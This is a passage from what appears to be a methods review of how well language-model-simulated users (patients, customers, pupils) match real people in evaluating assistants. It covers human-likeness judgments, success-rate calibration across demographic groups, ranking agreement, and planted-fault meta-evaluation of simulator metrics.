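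The entropy of the simulated answers, H(X̂), measures their variety in bits. It is the sum of I(Π; X̂), the information the persona Π gives about the answers, and H(X̂ | Π), the randomness left in each answer once the persona is fixed. Simulated patients can therefore differ only because their descriptions differ or because the model answers at random. A label that names one of four severities carries at most 2 bits, while 400 different client descriptions could carry up to 8.6 bits.

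Adding independent noise until the simulated patients varied as much as the real ones made their combinations of symptoms less realistic. The similarity between their symptom correlations and those in the population fell from between 0.13 and 0.61 to between 0.01 and 0.12, while real samples scored between 0.53 and 0.77. Making simulated patients forget or misstate facts at random may have the same effect.

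To test whether anyone imitating a patient would overdo the symptoms, the study compared the models with people who had feigned injury. In an earlier experiment on post-traumatic symptoms, 39 uninjured students had pretended to be injured, supposedly to obtain a tuition deduction. At matched totals, they answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as 69 injured students, a difference that chance could explain. No model playing an injured student exceeded 0.37. The groups are small, but the gap between the feigning students and the models is large.

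The pattern also affects evaluations of assessment tools. In interviews, simulated patients given only a severity level came across as having nearly every symptom, so the interviews never tested whether the tool could recognise that a symptom was absent. The tool placed only about a quarter of these patients in their assigned severity band, compared with about half of those given a real person's symptom profile.

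This supports building fact lists from real records, including the denials. A list specifies the nine symptoms that a persona line leaves the model to fill in. But even when the model only had to put a real profile into words, the interviews recovered just half to two thirds of the variation between real patients. The model evidently loses some of a list's detail when turning it into conversation, and checking replies against the list one at a time may not reveal that the patients have become too similar.

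### Telling people from simulators

Evaluators also test simulated users by asking judges whether a person or a model wrote the messages. In *VISTA*, Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) did this with a customer-service agent for an international education platform. They collected 300 conversations, 75 with real customers and 75 with each of three versions of a simulated customer played by GPT-5.4. One version got its information only from software tools (such as a function that returns an order record), one only from the website's pages, and a hybrid from both. Four graduate students read only the customer's messages, without knowing their source, and marked each customer as human, bot or unsure.

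The hybrid customer was 6.3% more likely to pass as human than the one that used only web pages, and 18.7% more likely than the one that used only tools. Lu and colleagues suggest that the hybrid customer retrieved information more reliably and fell back on generic replies less often.

The judges never saw the agent's side of the conversation, so they could not tell whether a customer had answered the question or had volunteered something the agent should have had to ask for. Suppose a lawyer asks the homeowner, "What have the roots damaged?" One simulator replies, "Ugh, the driveway's a mess and the stormwater pipes too. Arborist says it's the gum trees, plumber wants $6,400, and next door never answered my letter." Another replies, "Roots from the neighbour's eucalyptus trees cracked the driveway and damaged the stormwater pipes." Most judges would take the first for a person, even though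 it reveals three hidden facts that the question did not call for. The second reply is stiff but reveals exactly what it should.

In one example from the same study, a simulated shopper wanted to return an item, and the shopping agent asked for an order number. The hybrid shopper gave only the number. The agent then reported that it could not find the order, when it should have asked for details to verify the account. The shopper that used only web pages had picked up extra account details while browsing the site and volunteered them, so the agent completed the return and its fault stayed hidden. Early disclosure seldom changed whether the assistant succeeded in UserProxyBench, but it did in this case.

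An evaluator could hardly have detected this from ratings of human-likeness. On a scale from 1 to 3, two annotators rated the web-only shopper 1.97 on average and the hybrid 2.04, a difference far smaller than the spread of ratings within either group. The web-only shopper scored slightly higher than the one that used only tools (1.92).

Some automatic judges check a whole session for artificial behaviour. *PatientAct* (2026), which simulates therapy clients, gives its judge a list of warning signs, such as a client who resolves a core problem in one session, repeats the therapist's techniques back, or describes their psychological patterns too articulately. These would catch the overly compliant clients in the counselling study, but none of them covers whether the client revealed a particular fact before the therapist asked about it.

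Developers can also train a simulator to pass as a real user. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model when a judge finds its replies hard to tell from a real user's. When people had to choose between a real and a simulated reply, they found the trained simulator harder to detect than the version it started from, in both chat conversations and Reddit posts. The researchers treat the human results as confirming only broad trends, particularly on Reddit, where people found the task harder.

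This kind of reward favours whatever makes a message look human. If real customers tend to state their name, order number and complaint all at once, a simulator trained this way will probably learn to do the same, and will disclose facts prematurely more often as it becomes more human-like.

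## Comparing results obtained with simulated users and with people

To test whether an assistant would score the same with simulated users as with people, researchers have both groups attempt the same tasks in live conversations with it, then compare how often it succeeds. A replay cannot test this because it compares single answers to questions that someone has already asked. In a live conversation, the assistant responds to whatever each user says, so small differences in openness or patience can add up.

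The people in these studies usually role-play too, acting on a written description of a patient or a customer. The comparison therefore shows how people and models differ at the same role-play, and real patients and customers may differ from both.

### Patients in the Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether language models help the public make medical decisions, in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), 1,298 people in the UK worked on scenarios from a set of ten, covering conditions such as anaemia and gallstones. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they normally used, such as a search engine. Participants had to name the condition and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance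 or seeing their doctor.

When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, an article about an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers also had a language model play the participants. The prompt included the scenario as a paragraph and instructions to describe the symptoms in lay terms, keep messages short, use no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms. These simulated participants identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases. Accuracy was about 34 points lower with simulated patients than with the full scenario, and at least another 26 points lower with people.

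Some of the loss came from people giving the model incomplete or incorrect information, which the researchers often found in the 30 conversations they read. One participant with the gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow a takeaway, but didn't say exactly where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

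People also failed to use correct answers that the model had given them. VentureBeat reports that GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but less than 34.5% of participants' final answers named one. A likely reason, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, is that the replies often mixed good and bad information, which people struggled to tell apart.

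A fact-list user can reproduce only the drop in performance caused by missing information. In MediQ and LexPilot, the evaluator scores the assistant's own conclusion, so an assistant that reached the right conclusion but explained it badly would not lose points.

The trial's participants worked from written scenarios and did not have the illnesses described. One scenario describes a student who gets a crippling headache on a night out, and it includes distracting details such as his recent exams. Someone who had that headache could say where it hurt without consulting a text, but the pain might make their messages worse. The trial's figures could therefore be too low or too high for real patients.

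The three models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. That alone would not close much of the gap, since these three already identified 94.9% of the conditions from the complete text. To close more of it, a newer assistant would have to be better at asking for missing information or explaining its advice.

### Customers who make the task easier

In a much larger customer service comparison, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. Each task had a written instruction, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle on certain conditions. Three separate batches of people covered the full set of tasks.

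GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, up to 77.8%, and fewer with the four models that developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the fine-tuned models' poor grasp of complex instructions, so those scores are not evidence that these models simulate people realistically.

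The simulated customers generally put more details in each message. UserLM-8B, one of the fine-tuned models, gave 4.8 identifiers such as order numbers and email addresses per message, compared with 2.6 for people. In one retail task, the assistant asked for a name and postcode, and the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When the assistant later asked which order he meant, he wasn't sure, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

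Early disclosure alone does not explain the inflated success rates, because UserLM-8B gave away the most identifiers in this comparison and still had a lower success rate than people. UserProxyBench likewise found that early disclosure had little effect on success. The simulated users' cooperation probably matters more. In an airline task, when the assistant pulled up the wrong reservation, the person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologized for being unsure which booking was which, then told the assistant to add three bags to the reservation it had just queried.

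Across all conversations, customers simulated by GPT-4o changed their approach in 19.1% of their messages, and human customers did so in 8.4%. Software counted these changes by searching for phrases such as "on second thought", whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake. The counts show that simulated customers are more accommodating overall, but not how they respond to a particular error.

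#### Generous ratings

After each conversation, the person filled in a survey about the assistant, and language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three steps. It also rated its willingness to use the assistant again 0.83 points higher, on a five-step scale. But it rated task completion 0.15 points lower than people did. A benchmark in which the simulated user grades the conversation would therefore make the assistant seem more pleasant to deal with than people find it.

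The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the expected one, is also a poor substitute for the survey. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Both judgments can be wrong, because a customer cannot see whether the assistant changed the wrong record, and the check may reject a solution that would have satisfied the customer.

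Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to judge how well each participant had played the part and filled in the survey, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a sample of 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, including six that a researcher had accepted. This filter removes careless participants, but probably also some who were vague or forgetful in the way that real customers are. The remaining participants may resemble the simulators more than an unfiltered group would.

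#### Sounding human and producing the same results

On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini simulate users more realistically by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages with polite phrases fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share with a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people, and the simulated success rates moved further from the human ones.

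In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) measure separately how closely simulated users resemble people and how well the results from the two agree. They reused 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. They compared overall success rates and also checked whether each combination of person and task had the same outcome with the simulated user as with the real one, because two sets of users could each succeed 60% of the time but fail at different tasks. The simulation methods ranked differently on human-likeness than on agreement of results.

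Kantharuban and Mueller's method, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's style and behaviour, then turns those numbers into written instructions for a language model. It reproduced people's success rates and the assistant's typical failures better than other persona-based methods did. In one of its two modes, though, CUE reads the whole human conversation before simulating that person on the same task. The researchers trained it to ignore the task and the outcome, but acknowledge that some of that information may remain.

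Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found a related difference in planning tasks such as organizing a trip. Except when choosing gifts, the 146 people tended to work step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. The simulated users talked only to GPT models, whereas people talked to several companies' models, so the choice of assistant could account for part of the difference.

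### Errors that depend on the task and the speaker

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much a result depends on the simulator by changing the model that played the customer in 115 retail tasks while keeping GPT-4o as the assistant. GPT-4o completed 67.0% of the tasks with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with another copy of GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the gap of nearly nine points between the two Sonnet models is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

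They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt four tasks each from a set of 18. They chose the 18 by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, then taking three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. GPT-4o completed 45.2% of the tasks with the American participants and 50.0% with the simulated customer.

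These averages look close, but the simulated figure had to be 50%, because the sample has equal numbers of tasks at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A more useful comparison takes each level separately, using an adapted form of expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_i w_i |h_i − s_i|

Here h_i is the success rate with people at level *i*, s_i is the rate with simulated users, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. Taking absolute values stops an overestimate at one level from cancelling an underestimate at another. The error for the American participants was 15.1 percentage points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that the simulated customer never completed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks that it completed in 60% of runs.

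The method exaggerates some of this error because the same five runs set both a task's level and its simulated score. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time and end up in the 0% level. Rerunning the simulator would then raise the score at that level. The shortfall at the 60% level is harder to explain this way.

Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by setting each task's difficulty from its average over all 31 simulators. They also measured how much people differ from each other. The calibration error between batches of people was 0.081, or about eight points. As simulated customers, GPT-4o had an error of 0.096 and GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.172. By this measure, the best simulators were almost as close to a group of people as another group of people would be, and GPT-5.1 was about twice as far away.

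#### Different people, one simulated score

Seshadri and colleagues also found that agreement between simulated and human results depends on who the people are. They compared white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. GPT-4o succeeded on 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second group's, so the simulated average of 50% was about right for the first group but more than ten points too high for the second. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among participants aged 55 or over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 members in this age range.

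Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the calibration error for the African American Vernacular English speakers by 4.9 points and raised it for the Standard American English speakers by 2.4. One simulator is unlikely to match both groups, so adjusting it to match people on average may make it less accurate for some people.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who caused the failure. With simulated customers, the assistant alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer caused 40.0%. With people, the assistant alone caused 24.5% and the customer caused 62.2%. This suggests that simulated customers follow their instructions more precisely, so the assistant causes a larger share of the failures. However, some of the human errors probably came from misreading the task sheet, and a shopper returning their own purchase would not make those.

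### When the order holds and the scores do not

Most evaluators want to know which assistant is better, and a simulator can rank assistants correctly even if all its scores are wrong. In the invented example below, both simulators overestimate the assistants' success rates by 15 points on average.

| Assistant | Success with people | Success with simulator 1 | Success with simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
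| A | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| B | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 55% | 60% |

Simulator 1 adds 15 points to every assistant's score, so their ranking and the gaps between them are correct. Simulator 2 volunteers facts that A would have asked for anyway but that B and C would have missed. It adds 5 points to A's score and 20 to each of the others, which puts B first.

If h_A and h_B are the success rates with people, and e_A and e_B are the simulator's errors, A stays ahead of B as long as:

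e_B − e_A < h_A − h_B

Simulator 2's errors for A and B differ by 15 points, more than the real gap of 10. The ranking depends on how much the errors differ between assistants, not on how large they are. So a very accurate simulator can still reverse the order of two almost equally good assistants, and a poor one can correctly rank a strong assistant above a weak one.

Researchers often measure agreement on order with Spearman's rank correlation:

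ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of assistants and *d* is the difference between an assistant's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Simulator 1 scores 1 and simulator 2 scores 0.5.

A study in which people talk to only one assistant cannot test whether simulated users rank assistants in the same order as people do. Seshadri and colleagues used only GPT-4o, and the people in Zhou and colleagues' study talked only to GPT-5.2. Their results are strong evidence against assuming that success rates with simulated users match those with people, but they do not show that simulated users rank assistants wrongly.

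### Ranking nine assistants in SimulatorArena

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of simulated users. In the study, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants, either solving a maths problem with the assistant as tutor or writing a document such as an email or a blog post. They rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and a separate call to GPT-4o rated the assistants.

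With a simple prompt, the simulated users wrote much longer messages than people did, averaging about 90 words in maths tutoring compared with 16. Dou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o extract a profile from each real user's conversation, covering what the person knew, how they wrote and how they interacted, for example how often they asked for clarification. With the best profile for tutoring, which covered only interaction style, the simulated users' messages averaged 24 words.

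The researchers compared human and simulated ratings across 27 groups, each pairing one of nine assistants with one of three difficulty levels or document types. The profiles raised the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. With the best profile for each task, a simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than $5 for a conversation with a person.

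The correlation across the nine assistants is more relevant for choosing one. In tutoring, it was between 0.85 and 0.97 for every version of the simulator, and a version without a profile had the highest value. In document writing, it was 0.17 to 0.47. People rated seven of the nine writing assistants between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was hardly any ranking among them for the simulators to reproduce. The simulators did identify the two clearly weaker assistants. With the full profile, the Pearson correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.93.

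Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to test 18 assistants, with a fixed set of 50 problems for tutoring. Seven of the 18 had also tutored people, although the simulator tests used a newer version of GPT-4o.

| Tutor | Rating from people | Rating with simulated pupils | People who solved the problem | Simulated pupils who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.41 | 8.84 | 77.6% | 76% |
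| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 66.0% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 65.3% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 64.0% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 70.0% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 50.0% | 46% |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 78.8% | 51% |

Ratings from people and from simulated pupils put all seven tutors in the same order, although the simulated pupils' ratings were up to a full point higher. Ranking the tutors by the share of pupils who solved the problem gave two almost unrelated orders. Phi-3 medium came first with people and next to last with simulated pupils, while GPT-4 Turbo went from fifth to first. Each figure comes from about 50 conversations or fewer, and people chose their own problems, so chance and the choice of problems may explain much of the disagreement. Even so, a simulator that ranks assistants as people do on one measure may not do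 so on another.

The profiles may also have made the match look better than it would be for new users. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation whose rating the simulator was supposed to reproduce. If a poor tutor left a pupil confused, the profile could describe the pupil as uncertain, and the simulated pupil would then have a bad session too. This cannot explain the results of the versions without a profile, which ranked the tutors about as well.

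Predicting the rating of a single conversation is much harder. In tutoring, the simulators' correlation with individual ratings was only 0.24 to 0.38. People also often disagreed with each other. When two people took the same problem to the same tutor, their ratings differed in 85.3% of pairs, and by more than one point in 55.9%.

### Testing the reaction to an unfamiliar assistant

Rankings of assistants are reliable when a simulator makes similar errors with all of them, but evaluators often need to test an assistant that behaves differently from earlier ones. Meshi and colleagues designed a test for this situation, called counterfactual validation, which checks whether a simulator given data on people using one assistant can predict how people would react to another.

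For ConvApparel, 897 people shopped for clothes in 4,146 conversations. Software sent about four fifths of the tasks to a good recommender and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched only part of the product information. Afterwards, people reported how they had felt at each turn. The average frustration score was 0.06 with the good recommender and 0.16 with the bad one, and the average satisfaction score was 0.38 with the good one and 0.23 with the bad one.

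The researchers then built simulators from conversations with the good recommender only and had them talk to the bad one. One simulator was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash fine-tuned on the conversations. Another looked up the three most similar conversations at each turn and used them as examples. Both showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had done. A third simulator, given only a prompt, largely stayed polite and patient.

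The simulator that looked up examples also passed the test in the other direction, adapting to the good recommender when it had only conversations with the bad one to draw on. Meshi and colleagues did not try this with the fine-tuned simulator because they had too few conversations with the bad recommender to train it.

None of the three simulators passed as human. A classifier trained to recognize simulated conversations gave them an average probability of 0.004 of being human. Evidently, a simulator can react to bad service roughly as people do and still have a recognizable style, and its reactions matter more than its style for ranking assistants.

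The measurement of frustration is a weak point. People reported their own frustration, but a language model inferred the simulators' frustration from the text. When applied to human conversations, the model overestimated the difference between the two recommenders, and its ratings agreed only slightly with people's own reports (Kendall's tau of about 0.17, where 1 would be perfect). Other people who read the conversations did no better. The study also tests only one kind of bad assistant, so a simulator that passed might still react implausibly to one that was repetitive or too formal.

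Like simulator 2 in the invented example, a simulator that stays patient with everyone helps bad assistants most. Suppose an assistant asks the homeowner with the damaged pipes ten questions about the garden before getting to the roots. A fact-list homeowner answers "I don't know" ten times and then calmly explains the damage, whereas many real clients would have left. An assistant that asked about the damage straight away would score only slightly higher, unless the benchmark counts turns.

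### What the simulators worked from

None of the simulators in these comparisons used a strict fact list.

| Study | Task | What the simulated user received |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford trial | Medical advice | A scenario in prose, with an order not to invent symptoms |
| Zhou and colleagues | Airline and retail service | A written instruction for each task |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Retail service | The same kind of instruction, without names or personality cues |
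| Kantharuban and Mueller | Airline and retail service | A task description, instructions on how to behave and sample messages |
| Dou and colleagues | Maths tutoring and document writing | The user's goal and, in the best versions, a profile |
| Meshi and colleagues | Clothes shopping | A shopping goal and, for two simulators, human conversations |

These findings apply only partly to fact-list users. A strict list should prevent much of the front-loading that Zhou and colleagues observed. But people volunteer information, so a strict list could also make a simulated client less forthcoming than a person, and an assistant might then score lower with the simulator than with the public. It is therefore unknown whether testing with fact-list users overestimates or underestimates how well an assistant would do with people.

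A fact list does not determine how patient a simulated user is or whether it understands the advice, so the problems found in ConvApparel and the Oxford trial probably apply in full. SimulatorArena's favourable result is harder to transfer to fact-list benchmarks because its tutors and writing assistants were rated on the whole experience of working with them, while these benchmarks mostly score the facts obtained and the final answer.

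Researchers could compare simulated users with people directly by giving both the same fact lists. For the tree dispute, each participant could study the homeowner's list, put it away, and then talk to one of several assistants. The simulated homeowner would talk to the same assistants. Comparing the facts each assistant obtained from participants and from the simulator would show whether the two sets of conversations rank the assistants in the same order, and how far the simulator's scores are from those obtained with people. Letting half the participants keep the list in front of them would also show how much of the difference comes from forgetting.

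## Testing whether the validation measures catch bad simulators

A good score for a simulated user is reassuring only if a bad simulator would have scored lower. To test this, evaluators can break a simulator in a known way and check whether its score falls. This is a form of meta-evaluation, which means evaluating an evaluation method.

The idea comes from software engineering. In mutation testing, programmers plant small defects in a program and count how many their tests catch. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to assess language models that look for faults in software design diagrams. Ranking six combinations of model and prompt by the share of planted defects they caught gave largely the same order as a manual review. The manual review was harder to carry out because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a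 fault. Pairs of reviewers gave the same initial verdict on only 65% of the faults that the models reported in undamaged diagrams, whereas planted defects are known to be there.

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, did the same for automatic scores for machine-written text. For example, they changed "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic" and checked whether each score dropped. For several kinds of damage, the scores did not change in the way people's ratings did.

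### Why each damaged case needs its original

A judge that raises the alarm often will catch many planted faults by luck. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how misleading this can be. He built a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always acts correctly, then planted single faults in its runs. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged, as when the agent issued a refund without the required eligibility check. A language model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, although it had no evidence of any of them. It flagged the fault-free originals just as often, so its paired discrimination was zero:

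Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their fault-free originals flagged)

When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all the faults of these four kinds and none of the 100 fault-free runs. Task success rates also fail to detect premature disclosure.

### Ten ways to break a simulated user

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* applies this method to measures of simulator quality. The researchers started from real sessions in which people worked with an AI assistant to make things such as web apps, games and design files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted a profile of each user's goal, constraints, preferences, style and stopping conditions. GPT-5.6 Terra then played the user in a new conversation with an assistant.

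For each session and assistant, the researchers ran a control replay with the normal setup and a damaged replay with one deliberate change. Both started from the same opening message and files. Unlike in the replays with recorded questions, the assistant could respond differently in each, so the two conversations could diverge by chance as well as because of the damage.

For measures that score single conversations, the comparison is the paired difference:

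d_i = s(control_i) − s(damaged_i)

A measure detected the damage if the 95% confidence interval for the average difference was entirely above zero. For measures that score groups of conversations, the researchers drew 200 random samples of 100 sessions and required the 2.5th percentile of the differences to be above zero. A suite of measures detected the damage if any of its measures met either test.

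They applied this rule to four earlier suites, which they adapted to these sessions. Three came from SimulatorArena, Lu and colleagues' VISTA, and SWE-Together, a benchmark that replays programmers' sessions with coding assistants. The fourth, Sim2Real, is the behavioural index from the study that compared 451 human customers with simulated ones.

| Damage | What changes | Earlier suites that detected it |
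|---|---|---|
| Agent favouritism | The user excuses one assistant's mistakes and praises it more warmly. | None |
| Negative profile | The profile records annoyance with the original assistant as a permanent trait. | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Approving broken work | The user accepts faulty or incomplete work. | SimulatorArena |
| Premature stop | The conversation ends at about half its original length. | SWE-Together |
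| Front-loading | The user states every requirement in the first two messages. | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Changed goal | The user wants a similar but different product, such as a case analysis instead of a court petition. | VISTA |
| Removed constraints | The profile loses its firm requirements. | SWE-Together |
| Persona swap | The user writes in a contrasting style. | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
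| Co-debugger | The user diagnoses faults and proposes fixes. | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Language switch | The user changes to Chinese, or to English if the session was in another language. | SimulatorArena, VISTA |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six kinds of damage, VISTA five and Sim2Real none. They didn't all miss the same kinds, so an evaluator who used all four would have missed only agent favouritism. SimulatorArena nearly detected that too, as its confidence interval only just included zero.

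### A suite with three levels

The researchers built their own suite to fill these gaps. It has three levels, each scored from 0 to 100.

Ranking agreement (L1) compares how simulated and real users rank a set of assistants. A language model labels the user's reactions. Each assistant gains a point when the user accepts its work or ends the session, and loses one when the user corrects or rejects something. The suite adjusts these scores for the number of reactions before ranking the assistants.

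Population fidelity (L2) compares simulated users with real ones as groups. One of its four measures is the overlap between the kinds of message they send, such as reporting a bug or adding a task. Another estimates how much of the task information comes from the user and how much from the assistant. If *u* is the user's share, the score is:

ρ = [u_sim / (1 − u_sim)] / [u_real / (1 − u_real)]

S = 100 × min(ρ, 1/ρ)

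For example, if real users supply 50% of the information and simulated users supply 60%, ρ is 1.5 and the score is 67. A simulator that supplies too little information also loses points.

Trace fidelity (L3) checks whether each replay keeps the original user's goal, requirements and persona. In one undamaged replay, the simulated user asked for a YouTube channel about internet mysteries, although the original user had chosen one about alternate history. The L3 judge marked a major departure from the goal, but VISTA's goal score and SWE-Together's score for recalling the user's intent were both a perfect 1.00.

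### Requirements in the opening messages

Front-loading is the damage closest to premature disclosure, and it also occurs in undamaged replays. One real user described a house-hunting app for Kenya, named it HomeZoo in the third message and asked for deployment later. In an undamaged replay, the simulated user gave the name, the programming tools and the deployment plan in reply to the assistant's first question. Some control replays therefore already contain the fault, which makes the effect of the deliberate damage harder to detect.

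Most suites detected the damage. The L2 score for kinds of message fell by 6.8 points, and the control group scored higher in all 200 samples. The score for the source of information fell by 17.1 points, and the control group scored higher in 97% of samples. SimulatorArena's rating of writing style favoured the control group in 99% of samples, and VISTA's rating of consistency with the profile did so in 98%. SWE-Together detected the damage only in matched pairs, through its measures of coverage and scope. Sim2Real's index fell by 1.5 points, but the range ran from a rise of 5.6 to a fall of 8.8.

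These results apply to groups of 100 conversations. For single pairs, the best measure in each suite that scores individual conversations ranked the control higher only 53% to 58% of the time, with ties counting as half. When a tenth of a group's replays were front-loaded, the best measures had only a 56% chance of scoring an undamaged group above the mixed one, so an occasional leak would be easy to miss.

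Two raters tried to pick out the front-loaded replay from each pair and scored 50%, no better than chance, with half credit for "unsure". Across all ten kinds of damage they scored 56%, so reading conversations in pairs would not have been a good substitute for the measures.

Some sub-scores in the researchers' own suite rose when the simulated user said everything at once. The judge rated these users as closer to the original user's goal and criteria for accepting the work. A simulated user that recites every requirement gives the judge more evidence that it knows them. Factuality scores have the same weakness.

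Anyone evaluating with fact lists should be cautious about these detections for another reason. The writing-style rating probably dropped because front-loaded messages are long and read like specifications. A homeowner who adds one unrequested sentence about the plumber's quote might sound no different from one who waits to be asked. Even the score for the source of information does not depend on whether the assistant had asked for it, whereas Jain and Sandhu's criteria for premature disclosure do.

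### Higher scores for approving broken work

Two undamaged replays show why approval matters. In both, the simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One assistant delivered both image files, and the other delivered only prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so its feedback gave no way to tell the assistants apart.

When the researchers deliberately made simulated users approve bad work, the combined scores of three earlier suites rose. In matched pairs, the control replay outscored the approving one only 34% of the time with SimulatorArena's combined score, 37% with VISTA's and 29% with SWE-Together's. In comparisons of whole groups, the approving users scored higher almost every time.

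The components help explain this. SWE-Together counts corrections and signs of frustration as bad, and the approving users made about seven fewer corrections per session. This may be a reasonable way to score an assistant, but when used to score a simulator, it gives higher scores to users who never complain. SimulatorArena's interaction rating also rose by about a point. An evaluator who kept only the highest-scoring conversations would therefore have selected the ones with the least useful feedback.

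The researchers' suite detected the damage because the mix of messages changed, but the average of its four L2 measures did not fall reliably. Premature stopping raised the L2 average by 7.7 points. The control users talked for longer than real users, so cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic. The suite detected premature stopping only at L3, through the lost goals and requirements.

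### Six simulators and no overall leader

The researchers then used their suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. Three used the extracted profiles and differed only in the model that played the user.

| Simulator | Ranking agreement (L1) | Population fidelity (L2) | Trace fidelity (L3) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
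| Profile, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores at the three levels. No simulator leads on all three, and the top two have almost equal overall scores but different strengths. An evaluator ranking assistants would choose SimulatorArena's simulator, while one who needed each user to keep to the original requirements would choose a profile-based one.

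The lead in ranking agreement rests on few comparisons, since nine assistants form only 36 pairs. SimulatorArena's simulator had a Kendall's tau of 0.67, which corresponds to ordering 30 pairs as real users did. The Sonnet 5 simulator's 0.44 corresponds to 26 pairs. The order of four pairs could easily change with a different set of sessions.

### How far to trust a score of ten out of ten

The same researchers designed the faults and the validation measures that detected all of them, so the perfect result partly reflects how well the measures match those faults. A team with different concerns would have planted different faults.

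The rule for counting a detection is also generous. If a suite contains ten independent measures, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but larger suites still have more chances of a false alarm than Sim2Real, which had only one index. The researchers do not report comparing control replays with each other, which would have shown how often each suite detects damage where there is none.

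A measure that detects damage on average can still be a poor filter. When the researchers set the threshold of their best L3 measure so that 5% of damaged replays passed, only 10% of control replays did. That was twice the rate of most earlier measures, but an evaluator who filtered this way would discard nine in ten sound conversations.

Planted faults may also differ from the ones simulators produce on their own. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, instead validated its judge on real simulator failures that people had labelled. GPT-5.2 classified all of them correctly in three runs. The judge later flagged 714 trials, and the most common fault was ending the conversation too early, at 63.9%. Planted faults can still test for problems that are rare or that nobody has noticed yet.

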